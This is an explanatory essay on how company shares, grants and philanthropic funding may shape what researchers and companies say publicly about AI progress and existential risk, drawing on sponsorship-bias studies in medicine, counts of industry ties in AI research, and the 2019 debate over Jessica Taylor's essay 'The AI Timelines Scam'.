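# How money affects what is said publicly about AI research and existential risk

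## Money, speech and concealment: the background

Public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) depends heavily on people who earn their living from the field. Researchers at AI companies draw salaries and own shares, some academics rely on company grants, and charities that study AI's dangers depend on donations. They supply much of what the public hears about how fast the research is moving and whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Since at least 2019, people inside the field have argued about whether the money influences what they say.

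A company that sells AI has a financial reason to play down its dangers, while a charity that exists to study those dangers has a reason to play them up. Companies can also be suspected of playing up the dangers for money. Critics of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have treated its warnings of catastrophe as advertising for its shares.

### Who pays

Companies and their investors pay for most AI research. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026), a yearly compilation of statistics, puts worldwide corporate investment in AI at $581.7 billion in 2025, more than double the year before. That total includes mergers and takeovers, so part of it went to buying existing firms rather than to research. Spending on data centres and chips is larger still. *AI spending surge puts tech giants’ cash flow under scrutiny* (Chang, 2026) puts the 2026 capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft,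 Google and Meta at more than $720 billion, nearly three times the level of two years earlier.

Spending like that pays off only if AI keeps improving and customers keep buying, so share prices depend on what investors believe about AI and can change overnight. In late October 2026, Google's parent company, Alphabet, reported results below forecasts, amid fears that AI was hurting its search business. Its shares fell almost 13% in a day, a loss of $500 billion in market value according to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026).

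Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time three weeks later. It offered 980 million shares at $83 each, and the closing price on the first day of trading valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). The $81.3 billion it raised beat the record of about $75 billion that SpaceX had set in June. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's 5,300 employees will become millionaires when they sell, but that many cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then, some of the people who know Anthropic's models best hold equity that they cannot get rid of and whose price depends partly on what the public thinks of those models.

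Charities also stand to gain if that share price rises. Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a fund for public benefit, and it matches the shares that employees pledge to charity, in some cases three for one. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports an estimate that these commitments were worth $156 billion at $95 a share, and calculates that they were worth about $144 billion a few days later, when the price had fallen to $87.64. Each $1 change in the share price changes the total by around $1.6 billion. The estimate excludes the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity, worth about $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic's filing with the regulator describes that pledge as voluntary and revocable.

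Western governments spend much less on AI than private investors do. The United States awarded about $20.4 billion in AI contracts and grants over the twelve years to 2024, while private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025 alone, according to Stanford HAI. Britain's public research funder, UKRI, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years, according to UKPOL, a site that republishes political statements. The comparison is less clear for China, where state investment funds put $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023, according to an estimate cited by Stanford HAI. Public and company money also mix. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is providing £5.6 million of the British government's fund of more than £27 million for research on alignment, the work of making AI systems act as their makers intend, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s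 international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

Work on existential risk outside the companies is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. They supply most of the money given out by the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, lists ten other sources of money, including Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors (about $350 million expected in 2026), and the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI (about $250 million). The bulletin's figures for 2026 add up to about $1.8 billion, though many of its figures are guesses and some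 money appears twice. That total is less than Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta together spend on capital projects in a day.

Philanthropic funding is small by that measure, but it determines which independent groups exist. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, asked Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, whether safety organisations such as the research group Redwood Research would exist without donors. Berger answered, "That specific infrastructure clearly would not exist without philanthropic support." He also has to compete with AI companies for staff, and writes in his *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) that some candidates could earn millions of dollars a year doing safety work at a big AI company.

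Companies also hold most of the facts about AI models. In 2025 industry produced 87 of the 95 models that the research group Epoch AI classed as notable, and academia produced one. Developers did not release the training code for 80 of the 95, and Stanford HAI adds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest systems. Industry's share of the witnesses who testify about AI in the US Congress has also risen, from 13% to 37%, while academia's has fallen to 15%, according to Stanford HAI.

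### Distortion, obfuscation and conflict of interest

A hypothetical case helps distinguish the terms. Ines works for a company whose AI agent pays invoices for small businesses, and her shares in the company are worth more than her house. While testing the agent, she finds that about one invoice in two thousand makes it pay the wrong account.

A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest could sway a judgement that ought to serve another purpose. Ines has one because her shares could sway her judgement about the safety of customers' money. She had it before she found anything, and nothing she does next will change that. Saying she has a conflict of interest describes her situation and does not mean she has acted well or badly.

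People obfuscate when they make a relevant fact harder to find or understand, whether by silence, vagueness, selection or contract. They can do this with or without a false statement. Suppose Ines writes that the agent "handles the great majority of invoices correctly". The statement is true, but a customer who reads it learns nothing about the flaw.

Distortion is the gap between what the public record suggests and what it would suggest if speakers had no stake in the answer. Nobody can observe it directly, because nobody can see what the record would have been without those stakes. Distortion can occur without obfuscation. If the company hires only people who already trust the agent, they can all say what they think and the public will still get too favorable an impression. Obfuscation also doesn't always cause distortion. If a customer has already posted the flaw online, Ines's careful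 wording changes little.

A lie is narrower than any of these. Ines lies if she says the agent makes no payment errors, because she knows it does. To prove a lie, an accuser has to show what the speaker believed, and a careful speaker can usually mislead people without risking a lie. In an honest error, the speaker believes what she says. If a bug in her test had hidden the wrong payments, Ines would have cleared the agent in good faith, whether or not she owned shares. Honest errors should also sometimes favor the product and sometimes count against it, so if a company's mistakes nearly always flatter its product, honest error probably doesn't explain them all.

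Legitimate confidentiality is the hardest to separate from obfuscation, because both involve keeping quiet on purpose. Suppose the company tells its customers about the flaw at once, but withholds the exact invoice wording that triggers it for thirty days, since thieves would use it. This is legitimate because the reason would hold whatever the news did to the share price, the people at risk know enough to protect themselves, and the secrecy has an end date. If the company cites the thieves as its reason for hiding the flaw's existence, that is obfuscation. Outsiders often cannot tell the two apart, because they would need to see the secret to check the reason for keeping it.

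### Five routes from money to the public record

Money can reach the record through Ines's discovery in at least five ways.

1. Money decides who gets funded. Somebody has to pay for the test that finds the flaw, and Ines's company pays her to make the agent faster, so she came upon the wrong payments by luck. A charity that pays only for flaw-hunting tilts the record the other way, because its grantees have no reason to write up the weeks in which the agent worked.

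2. Money affects what a person comes to believe. Ines would much rather the fault lay in her test, so she checks the alarming result five times and the reassuring one once, and ends up sincerely convinced that the problem is tiny. The usual name for this is motivated reasoning: she reaches the convenient conclusion honestly, because she examined the contrary evidence more harshly.

3. Money influences which results come out. The company runs twelve tests, publishes the eleven that the agent passed and files away the one that Ines ran. This is selective publication, and every number the company prints is correct.

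4. Money buys contracts that forbid speech. Ines resigns, and to keep her shares she signs a non-disparagement agreement, a contract in which she promises not to criticise the company. From then on, a warning to customers could cost her the shares.

5. Money makes people leave things unsaid for fear of losing support. An academic friend hears about the flaw from Ines over dinner, but the company gives his laboratory free use of its models and he would like that to continue. He writes about something else, and nobody had to ask him.

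Contracts and unpublished results leave documents that a court, a journalist or an angry former employee can uncover. The friend's silence and Ines's sincere belief that the problem is tiny leave no such record. Anyone who reads a list of grants can see a skewed choice of projects, though it rarely looks like wrongdoing. Known cases will therefore tend to involve contracts and unpublished results, whether or not those do the most damage.

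### Why a stake proves nothing about a claim

Ines's shares have no bearing on whether the agent pays the wrong account once in two thousand invoices. Rejecting what she says because of what she owns is the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin.

A tester's shares affect how much her word should count with someone who cannot check it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that testers without shares pass 95 of 100 sound products and 10 of 100 flawed ones, while testers with shares pass 95 of 100 sound products and 60 of 100 flawed ones. A customer who starts at even odds and hears an all-clear from a tester without shares should now be about 90% confident that the product is sound (95 ÷ 105). The same all-clear from a shareholder should bring the customer to about 61% (95 ÷ 155). The shares remove most of the testimony's value, but the customer is still a little more confident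 than before. In the worst case, where shareholders approve everything, an all-clear carries no information, so it leaves the customer at 50% and gives no reason to think the product is flawed.

Readers also cannot avoid the problem by listening only to people with no financial stake, because almost everyone who knows a leading AI model in detail works for the company that built it. Critics have stakes too. A rival sells a competing product, a trader may have bet against the company's shares, and a safety charity has to keep persuading its donors to give. A reader who allows for bias in the company's claims but not in its critics' will therefore still get a skewed picture.

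### What would count as evidence of distortion

To show that money has distorted the public record, an investigator needs some idea of what people would have said without it. One way is to compare speakers who have a financial stake with speakers who have none. Medical researchers have done this on a large scale and found a funding effect, which means that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do. At Ines's company, an investigator would compare the staff's estimates of the error rate with those of outside testers who own no shares.

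In AI, the comparison is harder to interpret. Outsiders may disagree with insiders simply because they have seen less. People who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to join an AI company, and they would have said the same things without owning shares. Comparing what one person says before and after their financial stake changes avoids the second problem, but the person may have changed their mind for unrelated reasons. Researchers will be able to try this with Anthropic's employees once they can sell their shares.

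Private statements that differ from public ones come closer to proving concealment, though only by the person who made them. If Ines messages a colleague that the flaw will affect thousands of customers, and tells a journalist the same afternoon that errors are negligible, motivated reasoning doesn't explain the difference, because she clearly didn't believe what she told the journalist. The dates matter, because if the statements were six months apart, she could have learned something new in between. People also exaggerate to friends, so a single message is weak evidence, but a long run of messages that are all gloomier than the press releases is strong evidence. Such messages tend to come out through lawsuits and leaks, so a company that has had neither may look more honest than it is.

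Withheld results that later surface, as a leaked copy of Ines's test might, show what a company had and when, but not why the company withheld them. Laboratories leave plenty of work unpublished because it was dull or botched. The charge of distortion is much stronger if the unpublished results are mostly bad for the product and the published ones mostly good, but an outsider can check this only with a list of every test the company ran, and companies seldom publish one.

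## Sponsorship and results: what has been measured in medicine and in AI

Medicine has the best evidence on whether sponsors get the results they want. Companies pay for many drug trials, governments and charities pay for others, and most published reports name the funder, so investigators can compare results by who paid. In AI, investigators have mostly just counted how many researchers have company ties.

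### The funding effect in medicine

Andreas Lundh and colleagues wrote the standard review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), for Cochrane, an organisation that pools the findings of medical studies. They gathered 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies funded by others. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

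The reviewers expressed the gap as a risk ratio, which is the share of sponsored studies with a favourable outcome divided by the share of other studies with one. The ratio was 1.27 for results on whether the product worked and 1.34 for the conclusions researchers drew from their results. If half of the other studies were favourable on each measure, these ratios would mean that about 64% of sponsored studies had favourable results and 67% had favourable conclusions. Neither ratio is likely to be due to chance, though the reviewers rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. They had only four papers on side effects, too few to support a firm conclusion.

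Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did as well as others on randomisation, follow-up and the reporting of planned outcomes, and better on blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets the drug. They concluded that the standard checks on study quality cannot explain the bias in sponsored studies. Those checks assess how well a trial was run, but a company can choose what the trial compares. It can test its drug against a weak rival, or against a low dose of a strong one, and still run the trial impeccably. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often, so some of the bias enters when the studies are written up.

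Even without bias, sponsored trials could succeed more often because companies prefer to spend their money testing drugs they expect to work. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for people who plan trials, cites a median cost of $21.4 million for a company-funded late-stage trial. Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, reduced this problem by comparing similar trials. Across 2,725 trials, they found no clear overall difference in estimated effects between company-funded trials and others. But where the funder had a good chance to influence the trial itself, the trials exaggerated the treatment's effect by 12% on average, with a margin of error from 3% to 21%. A larger project, which Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues describe in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated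 Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*, has assembled 4,936 trials. In a preliminary analysis of about a fifth of them, the exaggeration was 10%.

The effect in medicine looks real but smaller than the Cochrane ratios suggest, and it probably depends on how much control the sponsor has. It also varies widely by subject. In animal experiments on statins, a class of heart drug, independent researchers measured larger benefits than sponsored ones did. The sponsored studies still reached favourable conclusions somewhat more often (18 of 19, against 21 of 28 independent studies), according to *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*. At the other extreme, *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* found that studies with ties to the meat industry were 16 times more likely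 to reach conclusions favourable to meat. Because the effect varies so much within medicine, a figure from there can't be applied to AI.

### How a sponsor can shift a field without changing a mind

A sponsor can influence what a field publishes without changing any researcher's judgement. Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how. Researchers in a field honestly disagree about methods, and some methods happen to suit the sponsor. The sponsor funds researchers who already use those methods. The funding helps them get more done, and because universities and journals reward productivity, their methods spread.

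The two philosophers use the example of drugs for irregular heartbeats. Companies backed researchers who judged the drugs by how well they suppressed the irregular beats, which they did. A large trial then tested whether patients lived longer. In 1989 its investigators reported that patients on two of the drugs were dying at a higher rate than patients on a placebo.

Suppose a field has 100 research groups, each publishing one paper a year. Fifty use a method that tends to favour a sponsor's product, and fifty use one that doesn't. If the sponsor's grants double the output of the first fifty, the field will publish 150 papers a year, and 100 of them will use the favourable method. Anyone who judges scientific opinion by counting papers will conclude that two thirds of it is on the sponsor's side, although the researchers are still evenly split.

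The imbalance grows when the groups retire, even if everyone is honest and universities hire on merit. If universities choose the next 100 groups in proportion to published papers, about 67 of them will use the favourable method. With the sponsor still doubling their output, those 67 produce 80% of the papers. A generation later, the figure is 89%.

Holman and Bruner argue that independent funding, including public money, can make the problem worse unless it comes with further restrictions. In the example, a public funder that rewards productive groups would send two thirds of its grants to the sponsor's side.

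The assumption here is that the sponsor's favourite method is no better than the alternative. If it is better, selection speeds up the science. Heart patients were unlucky because the favoured method was not better. A field usually can't tell whether the sponsor's method is better until someone runs the decisive test.

Tobacco companies deliberately selected which research to fund. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) recount in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that the companies' research council rejected proposals acknowledging that nicotine is addictive and funded work on whether keeping pet birds might cause lung cancer. The public learned of the motive only when litigation brought out the companies' documents in the 1990s. Abdalla and Abdalla wanted to know whether technology companies had built a similar position in AI.

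### Company ties in AI research

"The Grey Hoodie Project" searched the websites of 267 computer scientists at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto for funding from any of 14 technology companies. Of the 149 whose research funding could be established, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of the companies. Including student fellowships and past jobs, such as internships, raised the share to 84%. By this broader measure, 32 of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI (97%) had ties to the companies.

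That last figure is uncertain because it leaves out 16 ethics researchers whose websites held too little information. If none of them had ties, the share would be 65%. The figure also counts an internship from a decade ago the same as a current grant. Ethics researchers were as likely as AI researchers in general to have received a research grant (58% of each group), so the data from these four universities don't show the companies singling out their most likely critics for grants.

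Abdalla and Abdalla argued that the companies' money would influence academics even if the companies did not intend it to, because those who need grants will lean towards questions that the grantmaker likes. They did not claim intent, since they had no internal documents like those that exposed the tobacco industry. They also pointed out that Google had reasoned in much the same way when it questioned critical research from the Campaign for Accountability because Oracle, a rival company, funded the group.

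Meredith Whittaker, a former Google research manager who is president of the Signal Foundation, made a broader case in her 2021 essay *The Steep Cost of Capture*. According to a blog post about the essay, *The steep cost of capture* (2025), she argues that modern AI runs on old algorithms plus enormous amounts of data and computing power, which a few companies own. Academics need those companies' help to do prestigious work, so they praise the technology and ostracise its sceptics. Their apparent impartiality helps the companies win public money, most of which ends up back with the companies.

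The blogger sympathises but objects that OpenAI, the firm most associated with the boom, was not one of the old giants, and that feeding models more data and computing power turned out to work. Progress since 2021 has considerably strengthened the second objection. Academics who praised large models that year were right, even if some had company grants.

Newer studies cover many more papers, and their results depend heavily on what counts as a tie to a company. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences and counted a tie only when a paper's acknowledgements named a company as a funder. By this strict test, the share of papers with company funding rose from 4% in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022.

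The numbers are much higher for authors who work at a company. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on language processing, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. Almost 28% had at least one author with a company affiliation, and in 2024 more than a third did. Fewer than a tenth of those papers came from company staff alone, so most were collaborations with universities. Bosten and Kleinberg define every such affiliation as a conflict of interest, even though authors state it on the first page.

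Hidden ties are harder to count. The most careful attempt concerns research on social media, which involves several of the same companies. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) took 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals and searched public records for links between the authors and Meta, Google, Microsoft or X. They looked only at the years for which each journal asks authors to declare interests. About 49% of the papers had a link through funding, employment or earlier joint work, but a reader could have spotted one in only 20%. Joint work was the most common kind of link, and some scientists may not think of a past co-author as a competing interest.

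A third of the academic editors also had industry ties, as did about 30% of the reviewers whose names the journals published. Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that only one paper in five got from draft to print without an industry tie among its authors, editors or reviewers. The true share may be even lower, because public records miss many ties. When the researchers checked editors' CVs against those records, the records included only 14% of the years in which a company had funded the editor. Shares, consulting fees and unrestricted gifts mostly don't appear in such records.

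None of these counts covers the donors who pay for most independent work on existential risk. Gnewuch and colleagues put charities in the same category as public funders, so a paper with a grant from Coefficient Giving would count as free of industry money. A charity can select researchers just as a company can, and the calculation for the 100 groups would be the same.

### What companies publish on

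If companies influence AI research through selection, that influence may show in the choice of subjects. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers by six American universities. They used an OpenAI model to pick out the 1,178 papers that dealt with safety and reliability from 9,439 papers on generative AI dated between January 2020 and March 2025. Three foundations, including the Omidyar Network, funded the work.

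They argue that companies severely neglect the harms that appear once a product is in use. By their count, 4% of company papers dealt with high-risk subjects such as medicine, misinformation and persuasion, compared with 6% of university papers. The gap is modest and varies by subject. The table uses their keyword counts, which credit each institution according to its share of a paper's authors. The percentages are those counts divided by each side's total output, which was 3,578 papers for the universities and 1,527 for the companies.

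| Subject | University papers | Company papers | Share of university output | Share of company output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Hallucinations and other errors | 28 | 24 | 0.8% | 1.6% |

Companies wrote less than universities about medicine and misinformation, but much of that difference could be because universities have medical schools and social scientists. The two were about level on persuasion and flattery, with so few papers that one more or less would change the comparison. Companies devoted twice the share of their papers to their models' mistakes, which they would be unlikely to do if they were trying to keep embarrassing subjects out of print. Customers complain about mistakes, so commercial interest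 may well be guiding the research here, though towards a problem that the public also wants solved.

Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', which runs against the expectation that company money suppresses discussion of existential risk. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues attribute this partly to commercial motives and partly to a philosophy of existential risk that, in their view, draws attention to speculative dangers and away from present ones. They don't separate the two causes, which would be difficult because alignment research also produces chatbots that follow instructions, and companies can sell those. A paper on alignment may also have nothing to do with extinction, and the figures cover only what the companies chose to publish. They therefore can't show whether company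 money has made the public record on existential risk too gloomy or too cheerful.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues found a clearer skew in social media research. Papers with industry ties were unusually common in work on why people share false headlines, which tends to locate the problem in users. They were scarce in work on how the platforms operate, which tends to locate it in the product. Selection would produce this pattern, but the researchers can't tell whether the companies changed scientists' interests or picked scientists whose interests already suited them.

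### Do the ties change what researchers conclude?

Defenders of company funding reply that companies back the best researchers and that nobody can study leading AI without the data and computing power companies hold.

Citation data give some support to the first half of the reply. Of the company-funded conference papers from 2018 to 2022, 12% were highly cited by the measure that Gnewuch and colleagues used, compared with 4% of papers with public or charitable funding and 2% of papers with no listed funding. But citations are an imperfect guide to quality, since company-funded authors have more computing power and publicity, and they increasingly cite one another. The reply is also a better answer to a charge of corruption than to Holman and Bruner's argument, because a sponsor could fund only excellent scientists and still skew a field by choosing those whose methods suit it.

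*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts US federal spending on academic AI research outside defence at $1.5 billion, and reports that Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Research groups without industrial-scale computing power may be unable to reproduce or challenge companies' claims about their most advanced systems, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Even Abdalla and Abdalla concede that critical work is nearly impossible unless the companies open their systems, so academics who want to do it must accept a conflict of interest. A university that refused all company ties would stay independent but lose access to much of what it wanted to study.

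But the same dependence gives companies leverage. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), another paper led by Bak-Coleman, points out that the industry facing possible regulation also controls the data regulators would need. Researchers who rely on a company for access are in the same position as Ines's academic friend.

Readers can check more published AI research than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) covers 56,800 papers from five AI conferences. Between 2014 and 2024, the share of experimental papers that came with open code and used open data rose from 11% to 64%. The field as a whole became more open even though company involvement was growing for much of that decade. However, developers of the most powerful models seldom release the code that trained them.

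AI has no counterpart to the Cochrane review. To produce one, someone would have to collect many papers on the same question, such as whether a model's safeguards hold up under attack, and compare the conclusions of authors with and without company ties. Bosten and Kleinberg suggest comparing researchers before and after they join a company. The studies of AI described here establish that ties are common but do not measure whether they change conclusions.

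Poor disclosure would also make such a comparison misleading. When Bosten and Kleinberg wrote, the main association for language-processing research did not require authors to declare conflicts of interest. Some declarations are also wrong. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found ties in 42% of the 227 social media papers whose authors declared no competing interests. An investigator who trusted such declarations would count many tied papers as independent. In a hypothetical case, half of truly independent papers favour the companies and 67% of tied papers do, which matches the Cochrane ratio of 1.34. If 42% of the papers counted as independent have hidden ties, about 57% of that group will favour the companies and the measured ratio will fall to 1.17, halving the apparent effect.

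## The 2019 claim that short AI timelines were a "scam"

Research conclusions are rarely settled clearly enough to show whether a sponsor's money influenced them. Forecasts are easier to check because their dates eventually arrive. AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will match or exceed human ability across most tasks. In July 2019, *The AI Timelines Scam* accused people who made short ones of financial and political bias. Its author, Jessica Taylor, was a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. The essay started a long argument on the forum LessWrong, and several of the people who replied were AI researchers with timelines of their own.

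### How money could shorten a forecast

Taylor first argued that fundraising pushes estimates towards "soon". Optimists raise more money than pessimists, and anyone asking for a large sum has to claim that the project is worth it. An AI project is worth more if AI is close. Her example was the Human Brain Project, a European attempt to simulate the brain. Its founder, Henry Markram, predicted in a 2009 talk that a simulated human brain was ten years away. According to Taylor, the project received €1.3 billion from the European Union, although many people considered it a failure by 2013.

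Several of those details are wrong. When Markram gave his talk, he was running an earlier Swiss project, Blue Brain. The European Commission chose the Human Brain Project from six finalists, along with a project on graphene, only in January 2013, and work began that October. The revolt came in 2014, when hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter against the project's aims and management, and Markram lost his leading role the next year. The project closed in 2023 after costing about €600 million, less than half of Taylor's figure. It produced brain maps and research software, but no simulated human brain. The corrected history still fits her premise, since a very bold promise won a contest for up to a billion euros. But a single contest is little evidence of how often bold promises beat modest ones.

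Her second premise was that fear of a rival attracts even more money. She compared AI to the "missile gap", the mistaken American belief in the late 1950s that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. She called the gap a lie by the US Air Force, but one commenter checked her reference and found that it described bad intelligence and politicians who exploited it, rather than a lie. Her AI example was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a ten-year government effort that began in 1982 and cost about $400 million. Its engineers tried to build intelligent computers that carried out many steps of logical reasoning in parallel. They produced working prototypes but missed many of their goals, and Japan's computer industry had little use for the results.

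The history supports Taylor better here. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned in their book *The Fifth Generation* that Japan could take over the computer industry, and they called for an American response. Feigenbaum had helped found companies that sold AI software. The same year, the US Defense Department's research agency started its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over the following decade, more than twice the Japanese budget. Britain started a programme too. Fear of Japan clearly helped win support for the American spending, though the military also wanted vehicles that could drive themselves.

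Taylor heard the same reasoning in conversations about AI risk, where people argued that somebody careless would soon build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, so "we" had to build it first. She thought these claims had little evidence behind them, and that exaggerating them would give people a justification for taking more resources and make it harder to respond to a real threat, as with the boy who cried wolf. She also complained that one organisation kept secret its reasons for expecting AGI soon.

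### How the field treated its critics

Her third premise was that AI researchers punish people who doubt them. In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who taught at MIT, wrote a report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He argued that early successes had misled researchers, because people rely on things that the programs of the day lacked, such as a tolerance for ambiguity and a sense of what is essential. Dreyfus later recalled that AI researchers at MIT didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist there, confirmed this and made a point of eating with him. But Seymour Papert, another MIT researcher, also answered Dreyfus's arguments in a long rebuttal in 1968. Dreyfus did better than his opponents on timing. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrongly predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty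 years.

Taylor's modern example was Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had argued since 2012 that deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, would not learn to reason without help. In 2018 Marcus pointed out on Twitter that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, now seemed to agree with him. Zachary Lipton, a machine learning professor, replied that saying something louder isn't the same as saying it first. Taylor thought Lipton was admitting that Marcus was right and attacking him anyway, and took this as a sign that the field was uniting against a critic.

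Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave a more mundane explanation, which was that people objected because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for an idea others had held for years. Lipton thanked Christiano in the comments and said that Taylor had quoted him slightly out of context. He agreed with her that some people used talk of AGI irresponsibly or even to defraud. He also said that Marcus could be rosy about AGI arriving fairly soon, while he himself was considerably more sceptical. Taylor had used Lipton as an example of how the field defended short timelines, although he doubted them. She apologised and added a note to the essay. Marcus also had a commercial interest, having announced a robotics company the month before.

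Another commenter saw a deeper problem with the parallel, arguing that researchers attacked Dreyfus because they thought AGI was near and he was wrong, but attacked Marcus because they thought he was refuting a claim that nobody serious had made. Taylor replied that this looked like a dishonest switch from "X is true" to "everybody knows X is false", since some people plainly did think AGI was close. Her reply is partly fair, but to show a switch she needed to show that the same people had said both things, and she didn't. Rohin Shah, who ran a newsletter on AI safety research, thought the incentive was real and quite strong but that the treatment of critics was poor evidence for it, which is about right. He then admitted to doing what Taylor complained of, by giving short timelines significant probability without explaining why.

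### What Taylor did not claim

The essay's disclaimers make its thesis much milder than its title. Taylor accepted that deep learning was a major advance that might change the world substantially within twenty years. She wasn't certain that AGI would take longer than that, and she didn't deny its long-term importance. She thought it possible, though unlikely, that some researchers had private evidence that AGI was near. She also wrote that experts should judge the technical arguments on their merits, that many people were sincerely confused, and that most of what was going on was not conscious lying.

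The remaining claim is that social and financial pressures distort forecasts, mostly towards shorter timelines. Taylor still concluded that people were being fooled on a large scale, and cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected AGI within ten years. She left the technical case to others, in part because she felt Marcus had already made it. She added that she would have written a very different essay, or none, if she had found the arguments for short timelines convincing, so her essay on the incentives behind them was itself subject to a kind of selection.

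### Sincere bias and the word "scam"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, objected first to using "lie" or "scam" for what he called "honest reporting of unconsciously biased reasoning". He argued that if he called Taylor a liar, and then explained that he only meant she was probably a bit biased like everyone else, she would be offended. He thought she was doing the same to the people she criticised.

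Taylor answered with the example of Bernie Madoff, who ran the largest known pyramid scheme. She wrote that she didn't know how far Madoff realised he was lying, but that the scheme ran either way, and that such schemes often work by keeping things unconscious. Madoff was an odd choice, because he told the court in 2009 that he had known he was committing a crime. A commenter suggested a better example, Charles Ponzi, who began with a plausible trading idea and may have owed his investors too much to stop by the time he discovered that it couldn't work.

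Alexander argued in a blog post, *Against Lie Inflation*, that if sincere but biased statements count as lies, then nearly everybody lies all the time, and the word no longer singles out people who deceive on purpose. His argument is stronger than Taylor's. She conceded in her disclaimers that most of the people involved weren't lying knowingly, and "motivated reasoning" already describes what she had in mind. But an investor who backs a sincerely deluded founder loses as much as one who backs a fraud. Similarly, someone deciding how far to trust a forecast needs to know how often such forecasters are wrong, and can often ignore whether they are sincere.

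### Pressures towards long timelines

Alexander's more serious objection was that Taylor had looked at only one side. He thought she could have written an equally persuasive essay about biases towards long timelines, so this one shouldn't change anybody's mind. He compared her argument to calling the Democratic Party a scam because family loyalty and campaign advertising sway its voters, without asking whether the same is true of Republicans. He also noted that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of Taylor's targets were professors. He suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying.

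Sarah Constantin, a mathematician and writer, didn't think nonprofits and professors had any less reason to exaggerate than businesses. Universities and think tanks sell expertise, which is easier to do when a technology has great opportunities and risks that people need help to navigate. They may therefore have even more reason than companies to exaggerate its dangers. She added that this doesn't make the dangers unreal. Her point weakens Alexander's defence and, if anything, helps Taylor, since advice about a technology is easier to sell when the technology is about to arrive.

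Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, gave the best evidence for the opposite pressure. She wrote that long timelines were the dominant view in the field, and that researchers associated short ones with hype. AI had been through "winters", periods when disappointed funders withdrew, and many researchers feared losing credibility and money if another bubble burst. She linked to statements by leading researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. One link was to a 2018 article whose headline reported the view of Hinton and Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, that AGI was nowhere close. Another commenter observed that researchers could get most of the benefits of hype without the embarrassment by saying that AGI was far off but that practical uses of AI would be profound.

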